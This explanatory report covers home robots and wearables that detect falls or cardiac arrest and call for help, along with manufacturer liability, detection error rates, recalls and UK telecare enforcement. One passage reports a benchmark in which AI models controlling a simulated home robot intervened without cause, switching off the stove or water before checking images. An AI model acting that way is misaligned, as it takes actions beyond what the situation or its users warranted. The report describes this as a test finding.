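# Home robots that monitor vital signs and call for help: liability and the manufacturer's duty of care

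## How a home robot turns a sensor reading into an ambulance call

A health-monitoring home robot, which may be stationary or mobile, watches a person through cameras, microphones or other sensors and alerts someone when the readings suggest an emergency, such as a fall, a stopped pulse or abnormal breathing. Makers aim these robots mainly at older people who live alone. In South Korea, where about 42% of households consist of one person, the authorities counted more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024 (people who died alone and whom nobody found for an extended period), according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). Local governments there now hand out AI care devices, some designed to detect signs of such deaths. Older people seem to want this kind of help. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that when a Korean institute asked 104 people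 aged 65 and over what they would want from physical AI, emergencies and safety came first.

Courts have had almost no occasion to decide what the manufacturer of such a robot owes the person the robot monitors, or who is liable for the harm if it misses an emergency, calls too late or doesn't call, so most of the guidance comes from older devices and general law.

If an 84-year-old woman who lives alone collapses two metres from the robot her son bought her, breathing badly and unable to answer, six things have to happen before a paramedic reaches her. The robot has to sense the collapse, infer that it is an emergency, check with her, and call someone. Someone then has to dispatch an ambulance, and the crew has to get into her home. This alarm chain is less reliable than any single step in it. If each step worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, the whole chain would work only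 about 74% of the time.

### The alarm chain, link by link

The robot must first detect the fall, and the woman in the example fell within its view. Many people instead fall in the bathroom, behind a closed door. Safety checks during toilet use and bathing were the most wanted item in the Korean survey, at 32.7%, and a robot on a living-room table cannot provide them. The manufacturer chooses the sensors and what they are for. ElliQ, a lamp-like tabletop companion from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, has cameras, but the company says that outside video calls and selfies they work only as motion detectors that register when the user is near. The owner and the family control which room the robot stands in and whether it is switched on.

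The software then has to infer what the readings mean. A person lying on the floor may be in cardiac arrest or may be stretching. If the manufacturer raises the threshold for calling for help, the robot misses more real emergencies. Lowering it produces more unwanted calls, which send an ambulance to someone who does not need it and may keep it from someone who does. Testing is needed to establish how often detectors make each error.

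To reduce unwanted calls, many designs make the robot ask the person whether she is all right and wait for a reply before it alerts anyone. The maker must decide what happens if she doesn't answer. In one robot-vacuum design, the user can confirm or refuse help aloud, and the system notifies the emergency service automatically if there is no answer. A design that treated silence as "no" would fail the people who most need help, and one that repeated its question for five minutes would delay the call by that long. Slurred speech or a loud television could also mislead the robot. Robot makers often buy the conversational software from another company. The Korean doll Hyodol can converse using ChatGPT. The M1, a 15-inch home humanoid with fall detection that Zeroth sells from $2,899, uses Google's Gemini for conversation, DesignRush reports. If a bought-in model misinterprets "I can't get up",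 the fault may lie with the model's supplier or with the robot maker that chose to use it for this task.

To place the call, the robot needs power, a working internet connection, the maker's servers and usually a paid-up subscription. ElliQ stops working without electricity and Wi-Fi, and after a power cut somebody has to press a button on its base before it fully works again, which the woman on the floor cannot do. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, warns that internet phone services in general may also fail in a power or internet outage, and that a call to 911, the US emergency number, may connect without transmitting the caller's number or location. The maker shares control of this link with the phone carrier or internet provider. If the robot calls the son instead of an emergency service, the link also depends on whether he hears his phone.

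Dispatch means that a person takes the alarm seriously and sends help to the right place. Often that person works in a monitoring centre, a private call centre that answers alarms and contacts the emergency services. The address can be wrong even when everyone does their job. Internet calls go to the 911 centre nearest the address on file, and *Dialing 911 from VoIP*, advice from the Oregon emergency centre Tillamook 911, tells people who move to update that address so that responders do not go to the wrong place. According to the FCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, providers of home internet phones that stay at one connection point must automatically pass on a validated street address if they rely on an address the customer registered, but a validated address can still be out of date.

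Each extra person who checks an alert filters out some false alarms but adds delay. In a district of Hefei, in eastern China, a government programme has put door sensors and smoke detectors into the homes of more than 600 older people living alone. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes three tiers of responders, made up of family members, community workers and community officials, who handle around a dozen alerts a day. The system is a sensible way to find someone who has stopped their usual activity, but one of its alerts goes out only after the door has not moved for 24 hours, which is far too late for someone in cardiac arrest.

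Product announcements give the least attention to the last step, getting the ambulance crew into the home. The crew can arrive within minutes and still be stuck outside a locked fourth-floor flat. Unless someone has left a key with a neighbour, fitted a key safe or connected a lock that opens remotely, the crew has to wait for the police or break the door. The woman and her family control most of this, but the maker can at least ask about it during setup.

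### What home robots do about health in 2026

Most home robots on sale do much less than the scene above requires. The most important legal difference is whether a robot contacts emergency services or only tells another person.

ElliQ reminds users to take medication, suggests exercise, and, with the user's consent, can tell a chosen contact about pain or feeling unwell. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023) state that users cannot reach 911 through it and that it is not a medical device. A reviewer for The Senior List's *ElliQ Review* was "baffled" that a companion for people who presumably live alone had no emergency response service. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the price at $40 a month and up, plus a $250 initiation fee, and some public programmes supply it free.

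Samsung's system also leaves it to a relative to interpret the camera images and phone for an ambulance. According to Samsung (2026), if the SmartThings home system registers no activity from an older parent for a set period, it notifies the family caregiver, who can then send a camera-equipped robot vacuum through the rooms and talk through its speaker.

Hyodol, a soft doll with the manner of a grandchild, has moved from alerting a guardian or official towards alerting a staffed control centre. Its maker says about 14,500 are in use in South Korea. In a version that the city of Uijeongbu gave to residents living alone, holding the doll's hand for more than three seconds sends an emergency message to a guardian or official, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*. Under a newer link with the company SK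 Happy Connect, a user who says "Save me" reaches a 24-hour control centre, whose staff check the situation and in urgent cases connect to 119, the Korean emergency number. Venture Square's *SK Happy Connect and Hyodol, Emergency Control System Linkage* reports that a trial of the wider smart-home project grew from 10 households to 100. Both versions need the user to act, so neither would have helped the woman in the example, who can't hold the doll's hand or say the phrase.

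A robot that finds an unconscious person and calls an ambulance on its own exists as a research project. *Robot Vacuum Cleaner as First Aiders*, from St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences in Austria, describes a commercial cleaning robot that researchers adapted to detect falls and call an ambulance. The project's entry with the Austrian research funding agency, FFG, lists Bosch, which makes robot vacuums, and the Linz branch of the Arbeiter-Samariter-Bund, which provides medical alert systems. The alarm chain therefore involves several organisations even at the prototype stage.

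Continuous readings of pulse and breathing come mostly from stationary equipment. Seocho, a district of Seoul, has fitted the homes of 22 high-risk older residents with radar sensors that check heart rate, breathing and falls every five seconds and alert care workers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Care Innovation with AI'... Seocho District Launches Full-Scale 'Senior Care Platform'*. Some years ago, Samsung demonstrated a mobile robot, Bot Care, at a trade show. It measured heart rate and blood pressure on stage. When a wearable device detected a fall, it was meant to drive to the person and decide whether to contact a relative, a doctor or paramedics, according to Popular Science's *This may be the friendly robot face you see before you die*. Larger mobile robots in homes still do simpler things. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes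 a wheeled Stretch 4, on trial with a couple in New Hampshire, that prompts the husband, who has dementia, to exercise, eat and drink.

### Who could be responsible

Ian Stewart, a US product liability litigator writing for CLM, an association of insurance-claims professionals, lists four parties that may be liable when a home robot does harm: the hardware manufacturer, the developer of the AI model, the integrator that assembled the system, and the owner who gave an ambiguous command. For a robot that calls for help, the candidates also include the monitoring centre, the phone or internet carrier, the relative who was supposed to answer, and the ambulance service. Some of them will have contracts that limit what they pay, and a public ambulance service may have legal protections. The manufacturer stands out because it designed the alarm chain, chose most of the other companies in it, and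 put its name on the robot.

Stewart expects the first serious lawsuits to resemble the early ones over Tesla's Autopilot, with fights over proprietary data and manufacturers arguing that the user misused the product or failed to supervise it. The supervision argument looks weak for an alarm robot. A woman who bought one because nobody else was in the house can hardly have been expected to supervise it, although the manufacturer may argue that her son should have.

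### The legal concepts

The usual way to get compensation is a negligence claim. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm her; that the defendant breached it by doing less than a reasonably careful company would have done; that the breach caused harm; and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates, such as injury or death.

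Causation can be hard to prove because the robot did not make the woman collapse, so its maker is liable at most for the harm that a missed or late call added. If her heart stopped, her family has to show that an ambulance would probably have arrived in time to save her, which is often doubtful when a cardiac arrest happens at home. If she broke a hip and lay on the floor for fourteen hours, the added harm (dehydration, pressure injuries, kidney damage) is much easier to prove.

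Product liability law offers a second route, through a defect in the robot itself. A manufacturing defect means that a particular unit departed from its design, for instance because its microphone came from a bad batch. A design defect affects every unit, and one example could be a robot that takes no further action when nobody answers its question. A warning defect means that the maker did not adequately tell users about a danger or limit, such as the robot's inability to call anyone while the Wi-Fi is down. Stewart thinks failure to warn may be the theory that claimants can most readily use against home robots now, and that design claims get difficult when the software keeps changing after the sale, because it becomes unclear which design the claimant is challenging.

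Under strict product liability the claimant must prove a defect and causation, but not that the maker was careless. In practice this differs less from negligence than the name suggests, because many US courts judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative was available, which comes close to asking whether the maker was careful. Strict liability also developed around the sale of products. A monitoring centre sells a service, so a claim against it will usually have to be in negligence. Under ElliQ's terms, subscribers never buy the robot, and Intuition Robotics lends it to them for as long as they pay. Many US courts apply strict liability to companies that rent out products commercially, but the defence could argue that a loan bundled with a subscription is different.

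All of this fits a robot that topples onto its owner much better than one that stands by while she dies. The common law of England and the United States generally imposes no duty to rescue. A stranger who sees someone drowning in a pond and walks on has usually broken no legal duty, however badly he has behaved, because he left the victim no worse off than if he had never come by. A manufacturer can borrow the argument: without the robot, the woman would have been lying on the same floor. (Some European countries do punish people who fail to help in an emergency, but those laws address human bystanders.)

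The argument has known exceptions. Some relationships, such as that of a hospital to its patient, carry a duty to help. Someone who takes on a protective task, which the law calls an undertaking, can also be liable for performing it carelessly. The manufacturer's argument also fails on the facts if the robot left the woman worse off, for example because she relied on it and left her alarm pendant in a drawer, or because her son stopped phoning every evening once she had it.

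### Pendants, watches and what a robot adds

The closest precedents for home robots are medical alert systems, which connect a wearer's pendant or wristband to a monitoring centre; smartwatches that detect falls; and alarm companies that watch buildings. Like home robots, they all rely on a chain of device, connection and people, and their makers and operators have already been sued over alleged failures in that chain.

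A robot differs from these devices in ways that could raise what a court expects of its maker. A pendant cannot check on its user, but a robot vacuum can drive to the bedroom and show who is lying there, so it is harder for the maker to argue that the device could not have detected the emergency. A robot with a camera may also leave better evidence. Stewart lists what a claimant's lawyers will ask for, including the decision logs, the sensor data, and the exact version of the AI model running at the time. A robot can also talk, so a user may ask whether it would get help if she fell, and act on the reply.

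Reliance is probably the difference with the most legal weight. Intuition Robotics tells customers that users call ElliQ a "roommate" and that the robot's aims include earning its owner's trust. The company's code of ethics states that the AI makes unprompted recommendations "that are often trusted and followed by the users". Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the company, reproduce the code in full in *Building a companion*. In the code, the company also promises to limit how often the robot approaches the user and to be upfront about what it cannot do, partly to prevent over-reliance. An 88-year-old widower told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "it's like you have somebody living with you", and The Robot Report relays that users place ElliQ somewhere between a therapist and a spouse. A few interviews and a company's own account do not establish that anybody gave up a pendant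 for a robot, but a claimant's lawyer would quote them in court, probably alongside the clause in the terms of use that puts use of the robot "entirely at your own risk".

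## What tests show about detecting medical emergencies

Researchers have tested the early steps of the alarm chain (sensing, inferring and checking with the person) much more than the later ones. The best-documented product that performs these early steps and then phones for an ambulance by itself is Google's Loss of Pulse Detection, a smartwatch feature that the FDA cleared in February 2025 for sale without a prescription. Detecting a stopped pulse is harder for a robot because it doesn't sit against the skin as a watch does, but the watch's error rates are still a good starting point for what a robot's maker could reasonably promise.

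### From a lost pulse to a phone call

The Google Pixel Watch 3 detects a pulse by shining green light into the wrist and measuring how much returns, a method called photoplethysmography. The amount changes with each heartbeat as blood fills the small vessels. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes three checks that a reading must pass before the watch treats the pulse as lost. First, the pulsing part of the signal must drop suddenly while the wrist is still. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely it is that the wearer has just lost their pulse. If the estimate is high enough, the watch turns on more lights and light sensors to look for a pulse too weak to show up in the ordinary reading.

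The watch checks with the wearer only after its background checks, which can take up to 20 seconds according to Google's user instructions, *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025). It first vibrates and displays a message for 15 seconds, during which a tap, an arm movement or a returning pulse cancels the alert. It then adds a loud sound and a 20-second countdown, which only a tap on the screen will stop. If the wearer has still not responded, the watch tries to call the emergency services and plays them an automated message with the location. Close to a minute can therefore pass between the loss of the pulse and the call.

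The feature is off by default and analyses data only when the wearer is still. Google has not tested it on people with cognitive impairment or reduced blood flow to the wrist, or on those at high risk of sudden cardiac death, such as people with coronary artery disease. Many of the older people that home robot makers target belong to one of these groups.

### Imitating a cardiac arrest with a tourniquet

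Shah and Sunshine estimate that recording a few hundred cardiac arrests as they happened would take millions of person-years of watch wear, because arrests are so rare. The Google team therefore began with patients already scheduled for a test of an implanted defibrillator, in which doctors briefly stop the heart. The patients wore a watch during the test. The signal at the wrist looked much the same as when an inflated tourniquet cut off the blood supply to the arm of someone whose heart was beating normally. Tourniquets are safer and quicker, so the team used them to imitate arrests in 99 people, and added data from more than 100,000 hours of everyday wear by people whose pulse never stopped.

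Fitbit, Google's wearables company, reported the final tests to the FDA, and Innolitics' *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025) reproduces the FDA's summary. In a study of 135 people, the watch had a sensitivity of 69.3% (95% confidence interval 64.3% to 74.1%). This fell to 64.5% after Fitbit adjusted for how the watch performed following a simulated collapse. The watch made no unwanted call on 99.965% of days without an emergency, a measure called day-level specificity. Google's instructions give this as one unwanted call in 7.75 user-years.

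A tourniquet simulates a sudden loss of pulse, but real arrests often develop differently. Edgar, Jansen and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* that in 60% to 80% of arrests outside hospital, the heart has a rhythm that a defibrillator cannot correct, and blood pressure may fall gradually beforehand. The Dutch team tested a different wristband on real arrests in intensive care patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support because of a poor prognosis. In the final test group, the algorithm detected all 23 arrests and raised one false alert in 172.5 hours. With so few arrests, the true sensitivity could be as low as 82%. The patients were also sedated and motionless, and an alert counted as correct if it came up to 15 minutes before the pulse disappeared.

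The first documented case from daily life involved a 64-year-old man who was cycling alone. Edgar, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable*, report that he was three weeks into a study of the wristband when his heart went into ventricular fibrillation, and his implanted defibrillator revived him. A data scientist later ran the recording through the algorithm, which detected both the arrest and the fall from the bicycle. The wristband had sent no alert because the study was only collecting data.

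Edgar and colleagues note that the European Resuscitation Council's 2025 guidelines recommend using wearable cardiac arrest detection only within formal research programmes, while Google offers its detection feature to the public in 16 countries. In a lawsuit, the claimant could cite these guidelines against a manufacturer that relies on the regulator's clearance.

### What the error rates mean for a million users

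In a sample of real-use data that Fitbit gave the FDA, the watch placed one call of any kind per 75 person-years, which would mean about 13,300 calls a year for a million users. The studies before launch suggest a higher rate. Shah and Sunshine report one mistaken call in over 21 person-years of wear, which would mean up to about 48,000 a year for a million users. The rate in Google's instructions would mean about 129,000.

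Edgar and colleagues put the incidence of cardiac arrest outside hospital at 50 to 100 cases per 100,000 people a year, so a million users would have 500 to 1,000 arrests a year. If all of them were wearing the watch at the time, it would miss roughly a third of the arrests, or about 150 to 350. Even then, at most about one in twenty of the 13,300 calls would be for a real arrest. The true share is probably lower, because Google tells people with known heart disease not to rely on the feature and few people wear a watch all the time. Still, fewer than 5% of people survive an arrest that nobody witnesses, so one additional rescue may justify many false alarms.

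Several things could explain why the watch calls less often in real use than it did in the studies. Each study figure is based on a single call, so chance alone could account for the gap. The confidence interval in the FDA summary runs from 99.804% to 99.999% of days without an unwanted call, or from one such call every 17 months to one about every 270 years. Study teams also counted hours of wear, whereas "real-world use" may include time when the watch was on a charger. People who get repeated false check-ins may also turn the feature off.

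Check-ins, which give wearers a chance to cancel a false alarm, probably matter most. In *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026) calculate that Google's algorithm raises about 1.43 false alarms per user-year before cancellations. Wearers in Google's published study cancelled 97% of them, which leaves about one call per 23 user-years. Innolitics reports that wearers cancel more than 98% in real use, and if the actual share is 99%, the rate drops to one call per 70 user-years. But if a million hard-of-hearing 85-year-olds cancelled only 90% of their false alarms, they would generate about 143,000 unwanted calls a year.

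UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026) describes a seminar at which Jake Sunshine of Google reported that the watch's false positive rate after launch was better than in the earlier research, and that emergency services had not complained of too many improper calls. Such data cannot measure how many cardiac arrests the watch misses, though. Operators can complain about unwanted calls, but a missed arrest looks like any other death at home unless somebody examines the watch afterwards.

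### Why catching more emergencies means more unwanted calls

Changing the alarm threshold to reduce missed emergencies increases false alarms, and vice versa, because readings from harmless events overlap with those from real emergencies. Sleeping on a bent arm can produce wrist readings like those of someone whose heart has stopped. A manufacturer can reduce both errors at once only by collecting more information, with a better sensor or by asking the wearer a question.

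Hup and colleagues compare Google's watch with HEART-SAFE and DETECT, two research projects on detecting cardiac arrest at the wrist. DETECT is the programme behind the intensive care test. Both projects chose high sensitivity. The last column shows how many false alarms would remain per user-year after the wearer has had time to cancel. Google's figure comes from Google's own studies.

| System | Sensitivity | False alarms per user-year, before cancelling | False alarms per user-year, after cancelling |
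|---|---|---|---|
| HEART-SAFE | 90.3% | 511 | 2.04 (20 seconds to cancel) |
| DETECT | 98% | 526 | 2.10 (20 seconds to cancel) |
| Loss of Pulse Detection | 67.2% | 1.43 | about 0.05 (35 seconds to cancel) |

DETECT's specificity was 99.9%, and that of Google's algorithm, before check-ins, was 99.6%. But DETECT raised more than 360 times as many false alarms, because its specificity is measured per minute and Google's is measured per day. If a robot maker advertises a detector as "99.9% accurate" without giving the unit, buyers cannot tell how often it will raise false alarms.

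To find out how much time people need to cancel an alarm, Hup and colleagues had 26 volunteers wear watches that went off at random moments between noon and 10 pm. The wearers cancelled 98.3% of vibrating alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20 seconds. For alarms that only made a sound, the figures were 89.4% and 95.5%, so the share still uncancelled at 20 seconds was about eleven times as large. This is a disadvantage for robots, most of which can speak to a person but not tap her on the wrist. The volunteers also knew that alarms were coming, the older group had an average age of only 60, and the study did not include alarms overnight. Sleeping on an arm is a known cause of false alerts, so check-ins may work worst at night.

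Waiting to call for help also causes deaths. Hup and colleagues assume that each minute of delay cuts the chance of survival by 6%. They conclude that Google's 35-second wait is longer than necessary, since 10 to 20 seconds would catch nearly as many false alarms. Their volunteers were awake and paid to be quick, so the case for a shorter wait is weaker for a frail person who needs time to find the button.

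The right balance between missed arrests and false alarms depends on who is wearing the device. *Design of the DETECT project*, the plan for the Dutch programme, explains that the programme prefers high sensitivity because missing an arrest is not acceptable in its intended patients. Google built its watch for the general population, where nearly every alarm is false and a public emergency service has to handle the calls. A design-defect claim could depend on this choice. The family of a wearer whose arrest the watch missed would point to DETECT's 98% sensitivity as proof that a better design existed. Google could reply that the DETECT design, even with a cancel window, would send the emergency services about two unwanted calls per user each year. That reply would be weaker from a company that sold its robot specifically to frail people living alone.

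### Fall detectors in real homes

Falls are much more common than cardiac arrests and easier to act out, so there are many more fall detectors, and their published scores are often close to perfect. One wearable in the review *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* distinguished falls from sitting, lying down and jumping with 100% accuracy. In that test, seven people performed 105 actions, 35 of which were simulated falls. A detector that catches all 35 falls could still have a true miss rate as high as 8%.

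Staging a hard fall is unsafe for a frail 85-year-old, so developers of radar fall detectors often use young volunteers or mannequins instead, and their test scripts leave out many slow collapses and faints, according to *Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living* (2026). Real falls are hard to record in large numbers. In an earlier study of people with multiple sclerosis, summarised in *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*, a system of wearable sensors and beacons detected 92% of real falls at home, with 0.65 false alarms a day. That result is based on 270 seconds of falling in more than two million seconds of recording.

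Fall detectors that do well in the laboratory can raise many false alarms in a home. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026), whose company, Senecta, is developing a home monitor, built two conventional detectors for a thermal camera, which registers body heat and does not show faces. On staged laboratory falls by people new to the detectors, one caught 94% and the other 100%, and both misjudged only about 1% of harmless clips. Over 76 hours of ordinary life in an occupied bedroom, the same detectors raised 23.9 and 14.2 false alarms a day, more than a household would tolerate for long or an emergency service should have to handle. The paper also cites older evidence that thirteen published algorithms for wearable sensors caught an average of 57% of 29 real falls and raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day.

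*TaFall* (2026), another thermal detector, achieved a false-alarm rate of 0.00126% in a long-term test in homes. As with the cardiac arrest systems, the number of false alarms depends on how often the detector makes a judgement. Judging once a minute would produce about one false alarm every 55 days, and judging once a second would produce about one a day.

An imperfect detector may still improve on what people have now. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* studied patients with Parkinson's disease and related conditions, and found that the care facility's routine reporting had picked up only 28.4% of the falls confirmed by video. Pendants have limits too. In a cohort of people over 90 cited by Junca and Junca, call alarms went unused in most falls. Whether detection improves health is less clear. The review *Digital Healthcare Approaches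 for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* found no confirmation that detection systems in hospitals and care homes reduce falls or related injuries. But a device that reacts after a fall can hardly prevent it, so for a home robot, the time people spend on the floor would be a more useful measure.

### Pulse and breathing without contact

A robot cannot hold a light against the wrist as a watch does, but a camera can estimate the pulse from slight colour changes in the face as blood flows through it. Radar, which the sensors in Seocho use, can pick up the small chest movements made by breathing and heartbeat. Such devices are usually tested by comparing their readings with those of a medical monitor. Good agreement shows that a device can count the heartbeats of someone whose heart is beating, but an alarm must also be able to tell a missing pulse from a face turned away, a dark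 room or an empty chair. Google warns that even the watch can give false alerts when someone takes it off and it registers as still worn.

Relying on breathing alone is risky because people in cardiac arrest may keep gasping for several minutes, and a sensor that counts chest movements could record the gasps as breaths.

US device rules require clinical testing of camera systems that measure pulse or breathing rate, but a maker could pass an accuracy test in healthy volunteers and still not know how its alarm performs. Google's tourniquet method is of little use here because it stops the blood in only one arm. The face stays flushed and the chest keeps moving, so a camera or radar aimed at either would register a healthy person. Volunteers can hold their breath to imitate stopped breathing, but to test for a stopped heart, a robot maker would need patients in a defibrillator test or in intensive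 care, as the wristband researchers had. Without such tests, a maker would have little basis for telling buyers that its robot detects a stopped pulse.

### AI models and robots that judge an emergency

A maker can show a general-purpose AI model a short video and ask whether someone fell, instead of training a special detector. Junca and Junca tested this approach with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same thermal recordings they had used to test conventional detectors. The model detected 69% of the staged laboratory falls. In the occupied bedroom, it raised no false alarms in 76 hours, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2 a day. It detected only 4 of the 9 staged falls there that happened in view of the camera and none of the 15 that ended out of sight, for instance behind the bed.

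One sentence in the model's instructions caused many of the misses. Under it, a person going out of view, including by dropping behind furniture, did not count as a fall. With that sentence deleted, the model caught 83% of the laboratory falls, all 9 visible falls in the bedroom and 13 of the 15 hidden ones, but it also began to count deliberate lie-downs as falls. A maker could unknowingly shift the balance between misses and unwanted calls by adding an instruction that seems like common sense. The records would also look bad in court. In 28 of the laboratory misses, the model described a fall in its written explanation but did not report one because the person had gone out of view.

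Replacing the model changes the error rate as well. With identical instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 86% of the laboratory falls, 3.7 Flash 80% and 3.8 Flash 69%, so upgrading from 3.5 to 3.8 would have more than doubled the number of missed falls. Sending the same clip to the same model twice changed the verdict in about 4% of cases. The median response time for a bedroom clip was 21 seconds, but during part of the study the model took minutes or did not answer at all. A manufacturer that relies on another company's model would have to repeat its tests after every update and decide what the robot does when no answer arrives.

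Robots that can act on what they see may instead intervene when they shouldn't. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 20 tasks in which they controlled a simulated home robot and had access to the household's sensors and cameras. In two tasks, a watch reports a fall and the robot has to find out whether the wearer is in trouble. Others involve smoke alarms, leaks and deliveries. The best model scored 61.9% overall. Across all six models, more than twice as many failures came from wrongly intervening as from failing to intervene, and several models switched off the stove or the water before looking at any images. The published scores combine very different tasks, so they don't show how often a model would have called an ambulance unnecessarily.

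In *From Companion to Guardian*, Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules to decide when to call for help. Their prototype, a robot dog, is the closest of these systems to the robot in the opening example. It acts as a companion until its camera software detects a rapid descent, prolonged lying or closed eyes, or its microphone picks up a phrase such as "I fell". It then asks "Are you okay?" and waits 60 seconds, or 40 or 20 if further signs accumulate, before it raises the alarm and alerts contacts. The word "help" triggers the alarm at once, but "I cannot get up" on its own starts the 60-second wait.

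All 105 automated trials of these rules went as planned, as did 25 staged trials in which one researcher dropped to the floor, lay down or closed their eyes about 1.2 metres from a fixed camera. The trials confirm that the timers work, but they did not measure how many real falls the system would catch, how often it would raise a false alarm, or whether the messages reached anyone. Meng and colleagues identify sleep as one likely source of false alarms, since a person asleep on the sofa would have closed eyes and not answer, which would set off the alarm after a minute.

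## What recalls, outages and unwanted emergency calls show

Tests measure how well a detector performs when it is switched on and working. In November 2017 Philips Lifeline, a seller of medical alert systems in North America, found that it had sent customers thousands of pendants whose fall detection didn't work at all. The pendant should alert the company's monitoring centre automatically when the wearer falls. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall HomeSafe AutoAlert Pendant, AAHB, or AutoAlert Fall Detector* (2018), a programming error had disabled this function in pendants that the company refurbished between late July and early November 2017. The recall covered 20,201 units in the United States and Canada, or about 4% of Lifeline's subscribers there by the company's count.

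Philips alerted subscribers with recorded phone calls and then letters, and promised replacements when it had them. Until then, users had to press the button on the pendant to get help. The button is little use to someone who has fainted or broken a wrist, which is why families pay extra for fall detection. One customer, whose 91-year-old mother-in-law wore the pendant, described the feature as "kind of like a reserve parachute" in WXYZ's *Metro Detroit family warns medical alert devices may not work as promised*. His family bought another company's pendant but could not set it off with fake falls. Fake falls are a poor test of a detector, but families have few other ways to check one.

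The FDA put the recall in class 2, the middle of its three classes, and attributed the error to software deployment. Neither the agency nor Philips reported an injury. Under product liability law, this looks like a manufacturing defect, because one batch departed from a design that otherwise worked. A claimant would therefore not have to prove that anyone was careless. She would still have to show that she fell, could not press the button, and came to more harm because nobody was alerted.

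### Alarms that failed after the sensor had done its job

A second Philips case lasted much longer. It involved mobile cardiac telemetry, which doctors prescribe to patients with suspected heart rhythm problems. The patient wears a heart recorder at home, software sorts the recordings, and technicians review suspicious events and notify the doctor of any that need attention. From July 2022 to July 2024 one analysis step in the software was disabled, and some events never reached a technician, including episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths but does not establish how many of these an earlier warning would have prevented.

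The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) lists about 130,000 "with 41,282 customers", all served by one copy of the software. The customers are presumably medical practices, and the 130,000 patients or prescriptions. The recall covers software versions 6.5 to 7.4, so the fault seems to have survived several updates. A wrong setting on a central server can fail every user at once, whereas a badly programmed pendant fails only its wearer. A robot that sends its readings to the maker's servers has the same weakness as the central server.

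The FDA gave this recall its most serious class and listed the cause as "use error". Philips (2025) called the problem a "software configuration issue" and said the company had found it through its own surveillance. Philips wrote to doctors in December 2024, five months after the fault ended. It left them to choose which patients' recordings it should analyse again and to tell the patients, although the doctors had not caused the fault. If the new analysis found an urgent event, Philips would put it in a summary report instead of notifying the practice through the usual channels. Nobody prescribes a companion robot, so its maker would have to contact users itself, as Lifeline did.

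In 2025 Dexcom recalled handheld receivers for its continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar, because the speaker could fail to sound an alert when the level was dangerously high or low. RegDataLab's *Z-1943-2025 Class I Ongoing* (2025) lists 36,824 receivers of one model, the G6, and says that faulty foam or an assembly error could break the contact between the speaker and the circuit board. Three other models had the same problem. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* reports at least 56 injuries and no deaths. Dexcom offered free replacements and told all users, including those whose receivers were not on the list, to test the speaker at every charge. It also told them that a speaker that passes the test may still fail later without warning.

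A speaker fault in a robot would also silence its check-in, so someone who was well might not answer. The relative's phone can fail to sound too. In 2024 Philips issued a correction for Care Assist, a mobile app for care staff, because the app did not play custom ringtones while an iPhone was locked with a passcode, according to the FDA. A robot that alerts a son through an app depends on similar phone settings, which the robot's maker doesn't control.

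### Telecare and the end of the analogue phone line

About 1.8 million British households have a medical alert system, known there as telecare. Many older units dial the monitoring centre over copper phone lines, which phone companies are replacing with internet-based lines. Ofcom (2025), the UK telecoms regulator, fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for mishandling the switch.

Ofcom found two failures by Virgin Media between August 2022 and December 2023. The company did not properly record which customers had telecare. It also disconnected telecare customers who had not responded to its efforts to move them, although it knew the risk. Their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre while the line was off. Ofcom concluded that this put thousands of vulnerable people at direct risk of harm. A customer who does not respond may be ill, confused or in hospital. Virgin Media now keeps contacting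 these customers instead of cutting them off, and it has contacted 42,991 telecare users to help them switch.

Two Virgin Media customers died in 2023 after their alarms stopped working, one six to eight days later and the other four to six days later. Comms Business' *Details emerge on incidents that halted digital switchover* reports that nobody has formally linked the deaths to the devices or the phone lines. Virgin Media's parent company said that both customers had underlying health conditions, that it had not supplied the alarms, and that it had no reason to think the disconnection played any part. The government said it held no information on whether the failures had contributed. A court would need to know whether either person tried to use the alarm, which the public record doesn't show.

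The fine would have been £34 million without a 30% discount for admitting liability and settling. It goes to the Treasury, not to the customers. The legal basis was narrow. UK phone companies must publish a policy for treating vulnerable customers fairly and comply with it, and Ofcom found that Virgin Media had broken its own policy. Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023) also covered the duty to provide uninterrupted access to emergency services, but Ofcom made no finding on that duty, for reasons of administrative priority. It is therefore still undecided whether cutting off a person's alarm line breaches it.

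BT, a larger phone company, avoided a fine. In February 2026 Ofcom raised concerns that BT's staff could wrongly record whether a customer had telecare, and that a customer whose alarm stopped working after the switch might wait too long for BT to restore the service. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users*, reports that Ofcom closed the case after BT agreed to add system alerts, staff training and checks after each switch, the last due by the end of November.

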